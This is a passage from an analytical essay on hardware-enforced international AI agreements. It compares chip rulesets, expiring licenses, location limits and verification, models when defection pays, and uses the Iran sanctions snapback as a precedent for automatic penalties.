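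People would provide some of the best evidence before any inspection. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for front companies, industrial buildings that could become data centers, and AI researchers who suddenly change their habits. A whistleblower could reveal a site of any size. Any of these leads could be wrong, and some would come from a rival government with its own reasons to make an accusation. So for legacy chips, people still have to find violations, and others have to decide whether to believe them.

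## Judging how much political judgment is left

Legacy chips leave people to decide whether a violation has occurred, but even a chip that blocks a run by itself depends on many earlier human decisions. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an international AI agreement into rules, institutions and technical mechanisms. The same mechanism can serve very different rules and institutions. Petrie and colleagues note that anyone from a chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the chip's ruleset, so someone who knows that enforcement is automatic still knows little about who is in charge.

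### A test for any design

An assessor can find the political judgment that remains in a design by listing nine decisions: what to measure, where to set the threshold, which chips to cover, who may sign, who renews, who runs the location servers, who can override a restriction, who keeps the keys, and what to do about legacy chips. The assessor can then ask who makes each decision, when, by what vote, and who can review it.

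The number can be set in different ways, though in each case the company sees only that its chips have stopped. Under a ruleset, five governments might set it every three months, by four votes out of five, with no review. Under a licensing system, one official might in effect set it for one company on the day its old license expires. There would be no vote, but the company would have a right to go to court.

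The table applies the test to a typical version of four designs. Where it gives no vote, the design leaves the voting rule open.

| Decision | Pure ruleset | Expiring licenses | Location limits | Verification, then a human finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Approvers, at each update, by all or most votes | Authority, at each renewal | States, when they choose a timing method | States, in the treaty text |
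| The number | Approvers, at each update, by all or most votes | Authority, at each renewal | States, when they draw the permitted areas | States, in the treaty text |
| Chips covered | States, in repeated talks | States or a national regulator | States or a national regulator | States, in repeated talks |
| Who may sign | States, before the factory loads the keys | Whoever sets up the authority | States, when they choose the landmarks | States choose who receives the evidence |
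| Renewal | Approvers, perhaps every three months | Authority, every few days to months | Landmark operators, at every check | Nothing expires |
| Location servers | None | None | Operators, at any time, alone unless several must agree | None |
| Override | Approvers, by a vote nobody has specified | Authority, by signing a new license | Operators or approvers | Unnecessary, since no chip stops |
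| Key custody | Each approver | Authority, or several regulators | Each operator | Inspectors guard the chips' own keys |
| Legacy chips | Governments, case by case | Governments, case by case | Governments, case by case | Governments, case by case |
| Finding in a single case | The chip | Authority, at renewal | The chip, using the operators' signals | Other states, once they have the evidence |
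| Review of that finding | None specified | A court, if a national regulator issues the license | None specified | Talks between states, then a treaty council |

In every design, people make whichever of the nine decisions arise. A pure ruleset automates only the finding in a single case. It is one of two designs in which nobody has said who would review that finding.

The designs also differ in how often people decide. Suppose 100 companies own large data centers. Approvers who update a ruleset every three months make four decisions a year, each applying to every company. An authority that issues 30-day licenses makes about 1,200 a year, each about a named company. Other governments, journalists and courts can follow four decisions much more closely than 1,200.

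### Rules and standards

Lawyers face a similar choice when they write any law. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before people act, whereas a court or an official does it for a standard afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard.

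"No training run above 10^26 FLOP" is a rule, and "no unreasonably dangerous training run" would be a standard. A harmless weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would break the rule, while a model that helps people make weapons might need only 5 × 10^25 FLOP and comply. Kaplow discusses these errors as overinclusiveness and underinclusiveness. Officials applying the standard could avoid both, but the developer would not know whether the run was legal until the officials decided, and no chip could apply the standard for them.

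Most of the work on a rule comes at the start, while a standard takes work in every case. If experts need 60 months of work to write a rule, and two months to judge each case without one, the rule saves work after 30 cases. Frequent revision reduces the saving. If experts update the rule every three months and each update takes ten months of work, at least five cases have to come up between updates to offset that work.

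Chips would count operations constantly, so it makes sense to settle the counting rules in advance. Very large runs may be rare enough for people to judge one at a time. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar compromise, in which chips would block the most dangerous kinds of training and developers of other powerful models would share verified test results for people to assess.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats a law's precision as separate from when its content is decided. Precision also does not depend on who applies the law. Inspectors can apply an exact cap of 10^26 FLOP just as chips can, so an agreement that relies on verification can still have precise rules. Under such an agreement, people decide whether to believe the evidence and how to respond. Licensing can turn even a precise rule into a standard, because the authority can reconsider the requirements at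 every renewal.

### The case for deciding in advance

States may find it easier to agree on a fair rule before they know whom it will hurt. A government that doesn't know whether it will lead in AI or be far behind in five years has reason to choose a cap it could accept either way. Once a company is accused, its own government will want to excuse it and rivals will want to stop it. A ruleset would apply the cap everyone had already accepted to allies and rivals alike, and no government could release its own chips overnight.

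In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) add a practical reason for using chips to check compliance. Nuclear inspectors can plan visits around how long a state would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and they can measure how enriched its uranium is. Computation leaves no comparable physical trace, and nobody can reliably predict when a new AI ability will appear. A chip that checks every training step removes the need to choose the right inspection date.

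This argument is strong for a rule that stays in place for years, but weaker for one that governments revise every three months, because at each revision they know who is training what. Suppose the company with 30,000 chips has used 6 × 10^25 FLOP when the approvers vote on lowering the cap to 5 × 10^25. If no other company has a run of that size, everyone voting knows that the new cap will stop this company's run. The approvers could exempt runs already under way, but a run that started the day before the vote could then continue for another 95 days under the old limit.

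### The case that judgment only moves

Critics can answer that automation moves political judgment into drafting, updating and renewal, where outsiders are less likely to notice it. For example, a government could help a developer that uses only 8-bit numbers by proposing an update that counts each 8-bit operation as half an operation. This would double the number of operations the developer could run, and the government would not have to argue in public for a higher cap. Letting a license expire can be even less visible.

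Verification is more open in this respect. Aarne and Petrie point out that an owner always knows what it is proving to others and can refuse an unlawful demand. The refusal has consequences, but both sides know it happened, and other governments have to say how they intend to respond.

To prevent abuse, Aarne and Petrie would limit any agreement to genuine threats to international security, write protections into national laws or constitutions, and keep enforcement off people's personal devices. It is easy to check that enforcement is limited to specialized AI chips. But someone would have to decide what counts as a genuine threat, and the governments that control the chips would probably want to make that decision themselves.

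The criticism is most convincing for licenses and location limits, because those decisions can single out one owner or region. The ruleset's approvers can answer much of it by publishing the code, explaining each change in plain language and recording how every state voted. Few people can read firmware, though, so smaller states and companies would need their own engineers to check the explanations.

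### When breaking the agreement pays

A design can leave little to human judgment and still fail because a government gains by breaking it. Aarne and Petrie's model of two rival blocs, which supplied the worked numbers near the start, gives a general condition. Keeping the agreement again counts as 1, and defeat and catastrophe as zero. Three quantities describe the alternative:

- U(W) is the value of winning an AI race.
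- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the first bloc to defect wins.

Defection does not pay if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie use 1.5 for the value of winning and 0.1 for the chance of catastrophe. They base the chance of catastrophe partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. They assume a higher risk for a race without coordination. With these values, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning stays below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 percent.

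Fast detection helps because it shortens the defector's head start. If the other bloc finds out at once, two equal rivals each have about a 50 percent chance. If it finds out very late, the defector's chance approaches 100 percent. Putting 1 in place of P(W|D) gives the point at which even the slowest detection is good enough:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, so P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

Aarne and Petrie's report mistakenly gives this threshold as 1/U(W). For a prize worth 1.5, that formula gives 67 percent, but the correct figure is 33 percent. The printed and correct thresholds match only when winning is worth exactly 2. The printed formula also implies that it takes less risk to deter someone from pursuing a more valuable prize, when it actually takes more.

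| Value of winning | Defector's chance must stay below: 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk | Risk above which detection speed stops mattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 84% | 89% | No limit | 20% |
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% | 33% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% | 50% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% | 67% |

In the last row, the three limits are below 50 percent, so even instant detection would not make the agreement stable. No mechanism in a chip can change this, because the instability comes from how much a government values winning and how little it fears a catastrophe. Those are political judgments too, and the two blocs may make them differently.

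Assigning losing a value of zero also makes the agreement look better than it is. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a government would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a nuclear war or lose control to AI. If losing is worth 0.2, the limit falls from 74 percent to 70. If losing is worth 0.5, the limit falls to 61 percent, and detection has to be much faster.

The same reasoning applies to joining an agreement. A bloc with an 80 percent chance of winning would value the race at 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, and would stay out of an agreement worth 1. The other bloc could offer concessions that raised the agreement's value to the leader above 1.08. So even a modest lead could get the leader better terms than the other bloc.

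### Why a ruleset may be less stable than verification

The same condition shows why Aarne and Petrie expect verification to be more stable. If the other bloc responds quickly, the defector's chance of winning might stay at 60 percent. Defecting is then worth 0.81, so the agreement holds. If a broken ruleset still binds the other bloc, the chance might be 85 percent. Defecting is then worth about 1.15, so the agreement fails.

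The size of the defector's advantage depends on how it breaks the ruleset. Opening enclosures one by one is slow, and others might notice before many chips were unlocked. By exploiting a firmware flaw, the defector could unlock a whole country's chips within days. If every update needs the defector's signature, it can also veto the repair.

The veto most harms the states that are still bound. A repair would stop other owners from using the same flaw, but it might not restrain the defector, whose unlocked chips no longer have to accept updates. The states still bound would also want to release their own chips to catch up, but loosening the rules requires the defector's signature too, so they could neither repair the system nor leave it quickly. Aarne and Petrie warn that this possibility could keep major states from joining, and that states caught in this position might take drastic action.

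An exit clause could let four of five approvers release everyone's chips after one state has cheated. But the chips could not check whether the accusation was true, and four states that wanted to escape the cap could make a false one. The approvers would still have to examine evidence and vote, just as they would under verification. With only two approvers, requiring both votes would let the defector block the exit, while requiring one would let either state leave whenever it likes.

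The model makes the comparison look more one-sided than it is, because it starts with a bloc that can already defect. Under verification, any government can order a forbidden run at any time, but under a ruleset it first has to find a flaw, which it may never do. A ruleset would therefore probably fail less often but do more damage to the honest side when it did. Which matters more depends on the chance of a flaw that unlocks many chips at once, and nobody can estimate that well before the hardware exists.

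Verification is also dangerous because when it breaks down, every state still has unrestricted chips and can begin forbidden training at once. In the model, this greater risk of catastrophe makes defection less attractive, so the agreement looks more stable. But if a government defects anyway, through overconfidence or a mistake, the result is worse.

Aarne and Petrie would prefer a ruleset if a short violation could bring a decisive advantage before anyone reacted. They think the advantage would have to come within hours, which they did not consider plausible in April 2025. At the useful rate in the example, a data center with 1.4 million chips, the planned size of Colossus 2, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 50 hours. Finishing a training run is not the same as gaining a decisive advantage, but with data centers of that size, governments would have little time to agree on what they had seen.

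The model also assumes that detection leaves no doubt about whether a violation occurred. In practice, governments would see ambiguous behavior, such as a refused inspection, and Aarne and Petrie expect stability to depend partly on how well states handle such cases. If a treaty council spends 30 days arguing about the evidence, those days add to the defector's head start, just as slow detection would.

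### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

International law has already tried an automatic penalty. In 2015 Iran agreed with six major powers to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from UN sanctions. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed new sanctions later, so the negotiators included what Just Security calls a "veto-proof path" back to the old ones. Diplomats call it snapback. United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) contains the text, which works like this:

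1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
2. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within 10 days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. Unless the Council adopts the resolution, the old sanctions apply again after the thirtieth day.

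A permanent member could veto the resolution in the third step, so one state could bring the sanctions back. Sedehi (2026) calls this a reverse veto in *UN Sanctions on Iran*.

Applying the four questions shows that only the clause's countdown was automatic. Any one of six states could start it at any time until the resolution expired in October 2025. Stopping it required nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto. The deal provided for an advisory board, but its opinion was not binding.

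The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Thirteen Council members said it no longer had the right. DW's *UN rejects US push to 'snapback' Iran sanctions* (2020) reports that the Council's president, Indonesia, said it was "not in a position to take further action". The countdown never led to a vote because a person declined to treat the notification as valid.

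France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on August 28, 2025. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), they cited a stock of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. They timed the notification so that the process would end before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October. They also offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The three governments based their notification on a measurement, but they decided when to send it and what they would accept instead.

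On September 19, the resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran received only four votes (Mishra, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, 2025). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for an extension also failed, with four votes in favor and nine against (United Nations, *Non-proliferation*, 2025). According to the Europeans, the sanctions returned on September 28.

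Russia, China and Iran said that nothing had returned. Sedehi sets out their main objection, that the Europeans had skipped the deal's own procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans had started that procedure in 2020 but never completed it, and had once made the same objection against Iran. Britain's ambassador replied that the clause required only a notification. The resolution's wording supports her, since it only "encourages" the parties to use the deal's procedures first. But the deal itself, which the resolution includes as an annex, supports the objection, since it describes a notification as the last step after those procedures have failed.

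The disagreement has since crippled enforcement. Sedehi explains that the committee in charge of the sanctions decides by consensus, so Russia or China can block any decision and even the agenda. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reports that the Council went a year without appointing the experts meant to monitor violations. On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the experts' mandate that 11 members supported. Russia argued that the 2015 resolution had expired the previous October, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

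A human finding did no better than the automatic clause. The governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in June 2025, but this restored no sanctions by itself. In September 2026 they voted to refer Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China again opposed the next step (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The automatic clause at least changed the legal position within 30 days, and governments that accept the change can act on it.

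Chips would have removed the weakness that appeared after September 2025. If the chips had held the participants' public keys and started a countdown on receiving a valid signature from any of them, they would have locked on time without a committee or a panel of experts. Russia and China could still have disputed the notification, but the chips would have stayed locked during the dispute.

The same chips would also have locked on an American instruction in 2020. They could have checked the American signature but not whether a state that had left the deal still had the right to sign. Unless the others had already agreed to remove the American key, the lock would have taken effect against the wishes of 13 members.

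A different stopping rule could have given the two cases different outcomes. If nine votes had been enough to cancel a notification, with no veto, the 13 objectors could have canceled the American one in 2020, while the four supporters of continued relief could not have canceled the European one in 2025. But this rule would also protect a state that had broken the agreement, if it could get nine votes.
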